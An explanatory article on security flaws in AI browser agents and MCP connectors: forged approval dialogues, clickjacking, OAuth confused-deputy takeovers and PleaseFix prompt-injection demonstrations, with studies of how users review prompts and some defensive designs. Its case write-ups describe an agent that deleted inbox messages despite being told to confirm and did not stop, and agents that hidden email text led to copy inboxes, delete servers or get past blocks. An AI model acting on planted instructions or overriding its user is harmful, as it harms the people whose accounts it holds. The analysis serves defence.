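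The attack starts with prompt injection, but it succeeds only if the user actually consents, based on a false description. Checkmarx says the attack worked on every developer who tried it but does not say how many there were, so the result shows that the trick can work but not how often it would. Checkmarx also notes that the model's behavior varied between runs.

A follow-up, Checkmarx's *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging*, notes that an attacker can put harmless text before the dangerous part as well as after it, so a user who scrolls up to the start finds nothing suspicious. Planted instructions could also change the one-line summary that Claude Code adds to the approval dialogue. In Microsoft's Copilot Chat, the researchers found that formatting codes in a command could change how it appeared, but only after the user had answered. In principle, an attacker could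 use such codes to draw a false box around a harmless command before the user answers, but this attack is still a prediction.

Neither vendor accepted that the reported behaviour was a vulnerability. Anthropic told Checkmarx that users are responsible for reviewing the whole prompt, "including scrolling up to see the entire prompt". Microsoft replied that the behaviour required several unusual steps by the user, did not reproduce reliably and came with warnings. Checkmarx disagreed with Anthropic but called its position consistent. Whether that position is reasonable depends on how well people review prompts, which Anthropic measured the following year.

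### Clicks on things the user cannot see

In clickjacking, the user's click is real but lands on something other than what the user sees. An approval box inside a web page is vulnerable to this because the page's scripts can change how everything in the DOM looks, including elements that an extension has added.

Marek Tóth, an independent security researcher, tested this attack on 11 password managers that run as browser extensions and presented the results at DEF CON in August 2025. A password manager adds a small menu to the web page, offering to fill in a saved login. The attacker's page makes this menu transparent and places it where the user is about to click, for example over the button that closes a cookie notice. When the user clicks to close the notice, they select the invisible menu instead. The password manager then fills in a hidden form, and the page sends the contents to the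 attacker (The Hacker News, 2025).

All 11 products were vulnerable to some version of the attack. With one click, Tóth could steal saved logins from 10 of them and one-time login codes from 9. In some scenarios he could also exploit passkeys, a replacement for passwords, in 8. To steal a site's login, an attacker needs a way to run code on that site or one of its subdomains, because the managers filled in logins on both. A flaw in a neglected subdomain could therefore be enough, as it was in ShadowPrompt.

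Six of the vendors had not released a fix when the report appeared, but Bitwarden released one soon afterwards. Socket, a software security firm that independently reviewed the research, said that 1Password and LastPass had classed the problem as "informative". In October, the vulnerability coordination centre CERT/CC concluded in a public warning, *Multiple Password Managers Vulnerable to Clickjacking Attacks*, that no single party could eliminate the problem. Website developers, password manager vendors and users each control only part of what makes the attack possible.

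Tóth tested password managers rather than browser agents, but he says the technique works on other types of extension. An agent that puts its "Allow" button in a web page would probably have the same weakness. Checking isTrusted would not help, because the user really does click. The side panel is safer because a page's scripts cannot make it transparent or move it under the pointer.

### Prompts that leave out what matters

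Even a dialogue that nobody has tampered with may not give the user enough information to decide. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, cites ChatGPT Actions and the default setting of the agent Manus as examples of products that ask whether to allow an action without giving any context. It reports that most approval prompts in released products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) explains why seeing the command is often not enough. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but a user who approves it allows whatever code the script contains.

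An approval dialogue may describe the next action precisely and still leave out the reason to refuse it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the auditor that file. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user has to know how the agent made the file to see the problem.

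The researchers tested whether a better display would help. They divided 80 unpaid volunteers among four versions of an approval prompt, and each person judged 12 requests, half of them wrongful. The first version showed only a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of the agent's earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around the action's overall effect. In the example, the user would read that the agent had built the file from raw invoices and was about to send it to the auditor.

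| What the prompt showed | Wrongful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, original instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged by effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from arranging it better is uncertain, because the plausible range for that difference included zero after statistical adjustment. Hossain and colleagues did not publish their analysis plan in advance, and they describe the results as exploratory. The results still suggest that many bad approvals come from poor prompts as well as inattentive users.

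The better prompts also took about twice as long to answer as the short description. That may be acceptable for an occasional payment but not for every click an agent makes. Real users might do worse than these volunteers, who had good reason to be suspicious because half the requests they received were wrongful.

### Approvals that come too late or last too long

An agent must wait for the user's answer before it starts. A user can ask for this in the prompt, but the model may not comply. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. A warning that appears once the agent is running, like the red banner in Claude in Chrome, also comes too late because the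 agent has already started.

An approval can also be out of date by the time the agent uses it. For example, the agent might change a file's contents or recipient after the user has approved sending it. In the design by Hossain and colleagues, the software therefore checks again if any details change after the user's review.

Other approvals last too long because users make them permanent. Claude Code users can write rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands, which control the computer directly. Anthropic counts 5% whose rules allow any shell command and another 43% whose rules allow programs that can run almost any code, which is nearly as permissive. A user who wanted to stop approving one harmless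 script may have allowed every later script as well.

A model can make a similar mistake when it decides whether an earlier approval covers a new action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks actions in place of the user. In a test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone further than the user wanted, the classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat approval of a similar action earlier in the session as covering the new one.

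Users often choose broad approvals to avoid constant interruptions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some involved both. The sample contains only reports of damage, so it cannot show how risky automatic approval is in general.

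### How closely people read

Researchers were studying inattention to permission requests long before AI agents existed. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues studied the screen that Android phones then displayed before installing an app, which listed everything the app could access. They surveyed 308 Android users online and observed and interviewed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Of the laboratory participants, 42% did not know the permissions existed. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

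Felt and colleagues did not conclude that the screen was useless, because a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe specific occasions when permissions had made them cancel an installation. The researchers suggested that such people could warn others through app reviews. That would not work for most of an agent's requests, such as a request to send an email, because other people don't see them.

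Other researchers have examined habituation, the tendency to respond less to something the more often it appears. Hossain and colleagues cite 2010 research by Böhme and Köpsell, which found that people tend to automatically accept consent dialogues that resemble familiar boilerplate. They also cite 2013 work by Akhawe and Felt, which found that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design.

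An agent can ask for approval far more often than a phone asks about new apps. Anthropic tested how this affects users with 1,053 paid testers recruited by a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of its real text, though the command would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

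The fall is consistent with habituation, but Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it did not, testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others, for instance by working faster. The testers also had less to lose than developers protecting work on their own computers, so they may have refused less often than those developers would.

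Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with its classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The company has a commercial interest in that change because it lets Claude work longer without interruption. Even so, the study weakens Anthropic's 2025 reply to Checkmarx, which relied on users to review every prompt carefully. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a command that was plainly dangerous, whereas Checkmarx's attack hid the dangerous part.

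Fewer prompts do not necessarily make people more careful. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant that handled email, a calendar and a trip. One group was prompted for every action. Another first chose a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. The rules group received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet it approved 66.8% of the prompts for actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40.3% in the other group. These percentages are not directly comparable, because people in the rules group saw such a prompt only if they had chosen "ask". But the rules group also blocked fewer of these actions overall, which was one of the study's preregistered outcomes.

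### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic reported earlier in 2026 that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August it gave the figure as 97%. Most requests are probably legitimate, as Anthropic acknowledges, so a high acceptance rate doesn't by itself prove that users approve without reading.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 of them are wrongful. A perfect reviewer would reject those 10 and approve the other 990, for an approval rate of 99%. Someone who approves every request without reading it would have a rate only one percentage point higher, despite letting all 10 wrongful requests through. To tell the two reviewers apart, a researcher has to know which requests were wrongful and count how many of those each person approved.

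In Yan's study, the assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved every action individually allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions and blocked 59.6% of the others. Someone who clicked without reading would have approved both kinds at about the same rate.

Approval also varied with the action. In the same group, 88.2% allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight, but 20.6% allowed it to post publicly that the user was travelling. Some approvals were probably deliberate, since a traveller might welcome the phone call without having asked for it. Yan recognises this by separating what the task required from what a person might want. The measured rate of "wrongful" approvals therefore depends partly on who decides which approvals count as wrongful.

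Anthropic notes that users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of plans, and suggests that people examine plans more closely. That is plausible, because a plan appears less often and describes the work as a whole. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the difference does not measure attention to security.

### Five chances to make a mistake

An attacker who can keep making requests can succeed even against a careful user. Suppose a user catches each wrongful request with probability s, independently of the others. The chance of catching all k requests is s^k, so the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − s^k. For a user who catches 90% of wrongful requests and receives five, this is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. To reduce it to 5%, the user would have to catch about 99% of wrongful requests.

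The calculation assumes that being fooled by one request does not affect the chance of being fooled by the next, which is rarely true. If the user gets tired and the probability of catching each request falls from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 over the five requests, the chance that at least one gets through rises to about 85%.

Other departures from independence lower the risk. Suppose nine users in ten catch every wrongful request and the tenth catches none. The average is still 90%, but the chance that at least one of five requests gets past a randomly chosen user is only 10%. A user who notices one strange request may also stop the agent before the attacker can make the rest. But an attacker can also learn from each refusal and word the next request more convincingly. The 41% figure illustrates the danger of repeated requests but does not estimate any user's actual risk.

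### What the box still stopped

When Anthropic announced its browser extension in 2025, Willison doubted that users could reasonably be expected to make good decisions about its security risks. The later studies largely support him when requests come one after another with little context. They offer less support for removing the approval dialogue altogether, because even an imperfect reviewer stops some attacks.

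In ask mode, Manifold's forged click still needed the user's approval before the agent could access the mailbox. A user who had not asked for an inbox summary had a simple reason to refuse. This request was much easier to judge than a long command or the history of a file.

A classifier does not fully replace the approval dialogue. In Anthropic's study, the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, but it missed six that people caught. Also, after a forged click, only the user knows that they never made the request.

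Anthropic advises people to keep personally reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems. But the number of approval dialogues is falling. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that, starting the following week, automated checks would be the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

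## The same fault in connectors

A connector links an assistant to an outside service, such as a mailbox, a calendar or a payment account, and lets it use that service with the user's access. An approval dialogue usually covers one action or one session, but the approval for a connector can stay valid for months. In 2025, researchers found connectors that applied a user's old approval to an attacker's program. Other researchers got agents to misuse their access through an ordinary email or a hidden interface on the user's computer.

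### Lending access with OAuth

Many connectors rely on OAuth, a standard that lets a program use part of someone's account without learning the password. To read a user's work calendar, for example, an assistant sends the user's browser to the calendar service's authorisation server, which handles logins and permissions. The request contains a client ID that identifies the assistant, a list of scopes (permissions, such as reading events but not creating them), and a redirect address, where the browser should go afterwards.

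The authorisation server shows a consent screen with the program's name and the scopes. If the user clicks "Allow", the server sends the browser to the redirect address with a short-lived authorisation code. The assistant exchanges the code for an access token and attaches the token to its later requests.

Most access tokens work for anyone who holds them, much like a session cookie. An attacker who controls the redirect address can receive the authorization code and may be able to exchange it for a token that gives access to the account. OAuth has a defence called PKCE, in which the program that starts a request creates a secret and must present it to redeem the code. This protects a code that an attacker intercepts, but it does not help if the attacker's own program started the request, because the attacker then has the secret.

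Authorisation servers often store a user's consent. If the same client ID later requests the same scopes, the server may skip the consent screen and issue a new code immediately. This is convenient, and reasonably safe as long as the client ID always identifies the same program.

### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as an open standard for connecting assistants to tools and data. An MCP server offers tools, such as one that searches a calendar. The assistant contains an MCP client, which gives the model a list of available tools and calls the ones the model chooses. Some servers run on the user's own computer and others on the internet. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that Claude's directory lists more than 950 servers and that millions of people use them every day.

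The first version of MCP did not require servers to check who was calling, because developers mostly used it for tools on their own machines. The March 2025 version introduced OAuth, and three more revisions, the latest on 28 July 2026, tightened the rules. Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers on the internet. About 41% let anyone use their tools without a login. Most of the open servers the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations, but one let strangers query more than 5,000 customer records. Another 30% of the live servers used OAuth, where the confused deputy appears.

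### One client ID for every caller

An assistant may connect to a server its developers did not know about, so MCP lets clients register automatically and receive a client ID. Most companies' existing login systems do not allow this. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports that only 27 of 660 authorisation servers supported it. Developers often work around the problem by making the MCP server a proxy. The proxy registers any assistant on request, but uses a single, manually registered client ID of its own with the outside service.

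The outside service therefore sees one program, however many assistants are behind it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains how an attacker can exploit this:

1. The user connects a genuine assistant through the proxy and clicks "Allow" on the outside service's consent screen. The service stores a cookie in the browser to remember that the user approved the proxy's client ID.
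2. The attacker registers a program with the proxy and gives an address on the attacker's own server as its redirect address.
3. The attacker sends the user a link that requests authorisation for this program.
4. When the user clicks the link, the proxy forwards the request under its usual client ID. The outside service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
5. The proxy sends an authorisation code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can then use the outside service as the user.

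The proxy is the confused deputy. The outside service checks whether the user approved the proxy, which the user did, but nothing checks whether the user approved the attacker's program.

The attack needs four conditions: a shared client ID, automatic registration, remembered consent, and a proxy that does not ask the user about each new program. The first three exist for good reasons, so the practical fix is to make the proxy ask.

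### Which check stops what

The proxy can show its own consent page before it contacts the outside service. The page must show the program's name, the scopes and the redirect address, and the proxy must record the approval for that program alone. In step 4, the user would see a request from a program they had never used. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the current specification, requires this consent for each automatically registered client. Obsidian found that some servers showed a generic page without the program's name or destination, which gives the user little reason to refuse.

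Even a good consent page fails if the proxy does not check who answered it. An attacker can approve their own program on the proxy's page and then get the victim's browser to finish the process. The victim never sees the proxy's page, and the outside service again relies on the earlier consent.

A state value closes this gap. When the user approves the program, the proxy creates a random value, stores it in that browser's session and includes it in the request to the outside service. The service returns the value with its answer. The proxy rejects the answer if the value does not match the one stored in the session of the browser that delivers it. Under MCP's guidance, the proxy must not store the value until the user approves. If it stored the value when the consent page loaded, a browser could carry a valid one even though its user had never approved the program.

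The third check compares the redirect address in each request with the registered one, character by character. This prevents an attacker from using a trusted program's client ID and changing only the address. It does not stop the attack described above, because that attacker registered both the program and the address. Obsidian therefore recommends limiting which addresses a program may register, for example to the user's own computer and a list of approved sites.

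Obsidian also found a way around the state check in a server run by Wix, a website builder. An attacker who controlled any Wix subdomain could place their own session cookie in the victim's browser, so the values being compared would match. The researchers simulated the vulnerable subdomain on their own machine and did not show that a real one was available, though ShadowPrompt shows that neglected subdomains can have such flaws. A special prefix in the cookie's name prevents the attack by making the browser refuse cookies set from other subdomains.

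### Square and FastMCP

Obsidian, which sells security for business software, reported flaws that allowed one-click account takeovers in several companies' servers in July and August 2025. It says the vendors fixed them in late September. One of the servers, run by the payments company Square, had its own consent page but did not tie the user's answer to the browser it came from. If a merchant had ever connected an assistant, one click on a crafted link gave Obsidian's researchers access to the merchant's transaction history and bank account details.

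According to Obsidian, Square closed the report as a duplicate, which suggests that someone else had already found the flaw. Square then restricted the redirect addresses that programs could register, but only for new registrations, so a program that an attacker had registered before the fix still worked.

FastMCP, a widely used toolkit for building MCP servers, provides better evidence because its code and fixes are public. Its developers had to repair the consent process three times in about seven months.

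In October 2025, GitLab's *GHSA-c2jp-c369-7pvx* (2025) recorded an account takeover through FastMCP's proxy. Miggo's *GHSA-c2jp-c369-7pvx* traces it to a missing consent check for the specific program and lists 2.13.0 as the fixed version. The next flaw was the one in Square's server. GitHub's *GHSA-RWW4-4W9C-7733* (2026) explains that the proxy did not check that the browser returning from the outside service was the one used to give consent. The finder confirmed this only with GitHub logins, but from the code, any service that skips its consent screen appeared to be affected. Version 3.2.0 fixed it.

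In May, Aikido (2026) reported that FastMCP versions 3.2.0 to 3.2.4 could, in some configurations, silently reuse a stored approval even when another website had started the request. The skipped consent screen was now the proxy's own rather than the outside service's. Version 3.3.0 prompts for consent again if the request appears to come from another site.

These repairs are easy to get wrong, so it helps if developers do not have to write them. Cloudflare's *Securing MCP servers* describes a library that stores the request on the server and ties it to the user's browser with a single-use code. The library reuses a remembered approval only if the program, redirect address and scopes all match.

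Square was probably not unusual. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found at least one authentication flaw in each, though not all of the 325 flaws concerned consent. About 68% of these servers passed users on to an outside service, as Square's did. The sample included only servers that allowed automatic registration and that the researchers could test from start to finish, so the result may not hold for other servers. The problem also predates MCP. Luo (2025), in *Back to the Future*, recalls 2024 research on one-click takeovers in platforms that link accounts for smart homes, voice assistants and workflow automation.

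The July 2026 specification moves away from automatic registration. A program uses a web address as its client ID and publishes its name and redirect addresses there. An attacker can publish such a page too, but the consent screen can then show a verified domain instead of whatever name the attacker chose. One program on the user's computer can still impersonate another, as the specification acknowledges. Adoption started slowly. After MCP had made this the preferred method, Obsidian found that only 3 of 78 authorisation servers supported it.

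### Forwarded tokens

A proxy should use two tokens, one that the assistant presents to the proxy and another that the proxy presents to the outside service. Some developers use the same token for both, so the proxy forwards the assistant's token to the service. MCP forbids this practice, which is called token passthrough.

A token typically carries the user's identity, the signature of the authorisation server that issued it, and an audience field naming the service it is for. martyn (2026), in *Bind Every MCP Token to One Server*, imagines a company with a public server for orders and an internal one for billing that both trust the same authorisation server. If the billing server checks the signature but not the audience, it will accept a token issued for the orders server.

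Now suppose the orders server forwards the user's token to the company's order system. The token has a valid signature and identifies a real user, but the order system cannot distinguish a request that came through the orders server from one sent directly by someone who stole the token, because the token is the same in both cases. A direct request bypasses any limits the orders server places on what an assistant can do, and the logs may name the wrong caller.

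Obsidian found this fault in an MCP server whose owner it does not name. The server had no consent step, so an attacker could obtain a token with one link. The token contained the victim's username and access key. It worked on the company's internal interface too, so the attacker could then bypass the MCP server.

Each server can fix this by rejecting tokens that do not name it as the audience and by obtaining a separate token for any service it calls. The authorisation server must also name the correct audience in each token. GitLab's *CVE-2025-69196* (2026) records that FastMCP issued tokens for a general base address instead of the server the client had requested, so a token could work on more than one server.

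Separate tokens do not fix the consent flaw. In the Square attack, the attacker's token was issued for the right server, so it would have passed an audience check. The ban on passthrough also gives developers a reason to build proxies, because a server that is not allowed to forward the user's token has to become a client of the outside service itself. The proxy still has to keep track of its callers, because the outside service can identify only the proxy.

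### PleaseFix: the order comes from the content

Correct tokens and consent screens do not help if the agent follows instructions in the content it reads. In August 2026, Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, presented such attacks at the Black Hat conference. It uses the name PleaseFix for any attack that hides instructions in content the agent is already expected to read. It tested Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Copilot in Edge.

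In these attacks, the click and the message are both genuine. The user asks for a summary and the agent opens the inbox, so checks on the click, the sender's address and the user's consent would all pass. The attack is prompt injection, in which text in an email gets the agent to act for whoever wrote it.

In the test on Claude, the user asked it to summarize recent emails, one of which contained invisible instructions. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reports that Claude's safeguards should have blocked an openly malicious script, so the researchers had Claude load a harmless-looking package from a server they controlled. The package copied the inbox and could share every file in the user's Google Drive. The researchers also took over Slack and X accounts by requesting login codes and having Claude watch the inbox for them.

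According to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*, a calendar invitation alone was enough to make Comet read local files and take the user's whole password vault through an unlocked 1Password extension. In other demonstrations, the agents reached programs running on the user's computer, such as database tools. Gemini deleted servers in the victim's Amazon cloud account, and Edge corrupted a database. Both browsers had tried to block access to such programs, but the researchers got past the block.

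The attack on Atlas involved a second deputy, Amazon's assistant Rufus. A comment on X led Atlas to fill an Amazon basket and change the delivery address to the attacker's. OpenAI had prevented Atlas from clicking the final purchase button but not from ordering through Rufus, so Atlas asked Rufus to place the order. The request came from the customer's logged-in session, and Rufus, like a service that receives a forwarded token, had no obvious way to tell who had initiated it.

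Notebookcheck reports that the attack on Claude worked even in ask mode, but does not explain what happened to the approval prompts. The user may have allowed every action on the mail site to get the summary, and that permission would also have covered the attacker's actions there.

The vendors responded differently. Anthropic received the findings in December 2025 and January 2026 and classed them as "informative". OpenAI acknowledged its report in January. SecurityWeek described both companies' flaws as unpatched at publication, when OpenAI was about to close Atlas, on 9 August. Perplexity blocked Comet's access to local files, but Zenity bypassed the fix twice. Notebookcheck reports that some of the five companies declined to change anything because they considered the behaviour intended.

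Zenity partly agrees with them. Its technology chief, Bargury (2026), calls the agents' broad powers "design choices, not vulnerabilities" in *PleaseFix*, but he objects to those choices, particularly to relying on the model's training as the main defence. His company benefits if customers share that view. The demonstrations show that the attacks can succeed, but the published accounts give no success rates and mention no independent repetition. The tests reported to Anthropic also predate the newer side panel, whose default classifier might have stopped Claude from copying an inbox to an unknown server.

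### Comet's local command interface

A connector can also give the browser access to the user's own computer. On 19 November 2025, the browser security company SquareX reported that Comet contained an MCP interface that could run programs on the user's machine.

SquareX's *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands* describes two built-in Comet extensions that users could not turn off. One collected browser data, and the other carried out the agent's tasks and could use the command interface. According to SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*, both communicated only with perplexity.ai subdomains. As in ShadowPrompt, a page's address was treated as proof of the caller's identity. SquareX claimed that an attacker who ran code on one of those subdomains, or took over one of the extensions, could make Comet run commands without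 asking the user.

SquareX demonstrated this by installing a malicious extension that impersonated Comet's data-collecting extension. The malicious extension injected a script into a perplexity.ai page, and the script sent a command to the agent's extension, which launched ransomware. Like ThisBash, the attack used a web page to reach the desktop.

Perplexity called the work "fake security research". It said that someone would have to load the malicious extension by hand, and that users must agree to install local MCP tools and confirm each command. SquareX replied that its researchers never saw a confirmation, and that they installed the extension manually only to demonstrate what the interface could do. SquareX also said Perplexity had not answered its report of 4 November. Perplexity said it could not open the report and had asked for access without success.

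Perplexity is right that the demonstration was not a practical remote attack. Loading an extension by hand takes several deliberate steps, and the other routes SquareX named, such as a flaw in Perplexity's website, were hypothetical. But an ordinary malicious extension cannot start ransomware, so the interface did let an attacker do more. BragJack later made one of those routes more plausible by getting a script to run on a Perplexity test domain.

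The main factual question is whether Comet asked before it ran a command, and SquareX's account has some support. SquareX told TechRadar (*Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims*) that outside researchers had replicated the attack and that Perplexity had silently updated Comet afterwards. Perplexity confirmed to SecurityWeek that it had added protections "out of an abundance of caution". SquareX did not claim that anyone had misused the interface, and Perplexity said it knew of no attacks.

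Anthropic had a similar dispute with OX Security in 2026 over MCP servers that run on the same machine as the assistant. To start such a server, the client runs a command from its settings. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that the research tool GPT Researcher let users supply this command, and that the command ran even if no MCP server started. Anthropic replied that this was not a valid vulnerability because the user has to approve the change to the settings.

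That answer is reasonable when people change settings on their own computers. It is weaker when a company runs the tool as an online service, because a stranger may supply a command that runs on the company's machine. MCP's guidance now requires any client that offers one-click installation of a local server to show the user the entire command and wait for approval.

The table sets out the main connector cases.

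| Case | Deputy | Authority it held | Who really asked | Missing check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square's MCP server | The proxy | The merchant's earlier consent to the shared client ID | A program the attacker had registered | Whether the browser completing the request had approved that program |
| Token passthrough | The server that forwards the token | The user's token | Anyone holding the token | Whether the token was issued for the service receiving it |
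| PleaseFix on Claude in Chrome | The browser agent | The user's logged-in accounts | The author of an email | Whether the user had asked for the action |
| PleaseFix on Atlas | Atlas, then Amazon's Rufus | The user's Amazon account | The author of a comment on X | Whether the user had agreed to the purchase |
| Comet's command interface | The built-in agent extension | The right to run programs on the computer | A script on a perplexity.ai page | Whether the user had approved the command (disputed by Perplexity) |

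## Checking the caller and binding approval to one action

A browser agent, like a connector, needs two checks. It must confirm that the user requested a task before starting it, and that the user approved the exact action before taking it. Some fixes take one line of code, while others require moving the agent's buttons or having its software determine what a click will do.

### Four repairs for forged requests

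The table runs from the weakest repair to the strongest. A vendor can combine them.

| Repair | What it stops | What it leaves | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reject scripted clicks | A script that clicks the start button | Forged messages; real clicks that an attacker tricks the user into making | Some keyboard tools stop working on that button |
| Accept messages only from one exact origin | Orders from neglected subdomains | Orders from any script on the permitted page | An extension update if the site's address changes |
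| Close the channel from web pages to the agent | All forged messages and clicks that start on a page | Planted instructions; other ways into the extension | The vendor's website can no longer start tasks |
| Keep the start and approval buttons in the side panel | Scripts that click "Allow"; pages that hide or move the button | Misleading descriptions and inattentive users | The user has to switch to the panel |

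Click and origin checks take little effort, but they can't distinguish Anthropic's code from another extension's code running on claude.ai. After ClaudeBleed, LayerX proposed two ways to identify the sender more reliably.

One was for the page to sign its requests to the extension. A signature shows that the sender could use a secret key. If Anthropic's server gave each claude.ai page such a key, an attacker's script in the page's main world, where LayerX's script ran, could read the key from the page's variables or intercept it on arrival. Browsers can store a key so that scripts can use it without reading it, but the attacker's script could still use it to sign its own request. If Anthropic kept the key on its server, the script could request a signature from the server through the user's logged-in session, just as the genuine page would.

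Signing requests would probably have stopped ShadowPrompt, because the CAPTCHA page on the subdomain would have had no key, but the exact-origin check does that more simply. If each signature also covered a single-use number, an attacker could not reuse a recorded request. However, signing cannot identify the caller when genuine and hostile code share a page.

LayerX's other proposal was to accept messages only from listed extension identifiers instead of web origins. Websites have no extension identifiers, so this would close the message channel to all web pages, including claude.ai. It would stop ClaudeBleed but not Manifold's forged click, which does not use that channel.

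A complete repair would therefore remove both the message handler and the click listener. Users would lose little, since the side panel could list the nine tasks. Users of a product like Gemini in Chrome would lose much more from a similar change, because its panel is a remote web page that has to send commands to the browser for the assistant to work at all.

ThisBash showed that the approval button should be in the panel too. But a panel protects its buttons only if their code comes with the extension or the browser, and in GlicJack it did not.

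A stricter design would ask for approval on the user's phone. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) found that, in simulated attacks, this added no measurable protection over a trusted dialogue on the user's computer. A phone should still help if the attacker controls the computer, but a browser agent can get most of the benefit by asking in its own panel.

### A system button inside an untrusted page

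Moving every button to a panel is inconvenient. In *User-Driven Access Control*, Roesner, Kohno and colleagues (2012) proposed an alternative called access control gadgets, which are buttons that an app can place in its own window but that the operating system draws and controls. An app that wants a photo embeds a camera gadget, and the user's click both takes the photo and gives the app permission to receive that one picture.

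The design protects both what the user sees and the click itself. The app cannot change the gadget's pixels or cover any part of it. The system activates the gadget only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, so an app cannot slide it under the pointer just as the user clicks. The system sends mouse and keyboard input only to the program the user is working in, and no program can create input for another.

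A fake gadget is useless to an attacker because clicking it grants nothing. But Manifold's script built its own button on claude.ai, and Claude's extension accepted it. If a browser offered a gadget for starting an agent, Anthropic could keep a start button on its website without trusting the other scripts there.

Roesner and colleagues built the system into a research operating system and ran two user studies, with 139 and 186 people. The results suggested that the system matched people's expectations better than the permission systems of the time. It avoids a separate prompt because the user already gives permission through an ordinary action.

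That advantage shrinks with a browser agent. A click on a camera button takes one photo, but a click on "summarise my inbox" leads to many actions that the model chooses later. Roesner and colleagues acknowledged that access is harder to limit when it doesn't coincide with the user's action. They suggested extra confirmations for permanent access, which seemed practical because only 5% of the popular Android apps they studied needed it. Their threat model covered which program gets access and when, but left out what data it receives. A gadget could therefore show that the user started the agent, but not that the user agreed to share a particular file an hour later.

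### Payment details shown by the browser

Online payments have the same problem, since a customer may approve one amount while a dishonest shop requests another. European rules require the approval code for a remote payment to be tied to the amount and the payee, so that changing either invalidates the code.

Passkeys alone do not meet this need. They use a standard called WebAuthn, in which the user's device signs a challenge, a piece of data from the website. A bank could put the payment details in the challenge, but the device does not display them, so the user sees only what the web page shows.

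W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026), a draft web standard, has the browser display the payment details. According to MDN's *Using Secure Payment Confirmation*, Chrome shows the merchant, the payment card or account, and the amount in its own dialogue. When the user selects "Verify" and authenticates, for example with a fingerprint, the device signs the data from that dialogue. The bank compares the signed data with the payment it expects. If a shop tells the bank that a purchase costs $100 but shows the customer $1, the amounts won't match, and the bank can refuse the payment.

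The draft is meant to remain secure even when malicious code runs on a trusted site, as in ClaudeBleed and ThisBash. A script could request a payment, but it could not change the amount in the dialogue or supply the user's fingerprint. W3C allows browsers to show the dialogue even when the user has not just clicked on the page. To prevent clickjacking, it suggests that browsers briefly ignore clicks after the dialogue appears.

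The draft also defines a test mode in which the browser simulates a user who accepts the payment, so that developers can test their sites. A browser agent should have no access to this mode, because it could then accept a payment in its user's place.

Browser makers would have to extend the design before it could protect most of an agent's work. It covers payments but not emails or shared files. *Dynamic Linking with Passkeys* (Delitz, 2024, updated May 2026) lists only Chrome and Edge as supporting it. The article also describes a proposed WebAuthn extension that would prove that the user saw the correct transaction details when signing.

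### An approval that fits only one action

An extension can apply the same principle to other actions without a new web standard. Suppose Claude is about to share file F with person P from the user's work account. The extension needs a record of approval that is valid only for this action.

It can make one from two standard tools. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, which in practice changes if any of the data changes. A message authentication code, or MAC, combines data with a secret key to produce a tag that nobody without the key can create. The extension's background process keeps a secret key, K, and uses it to compute an approval token, t:

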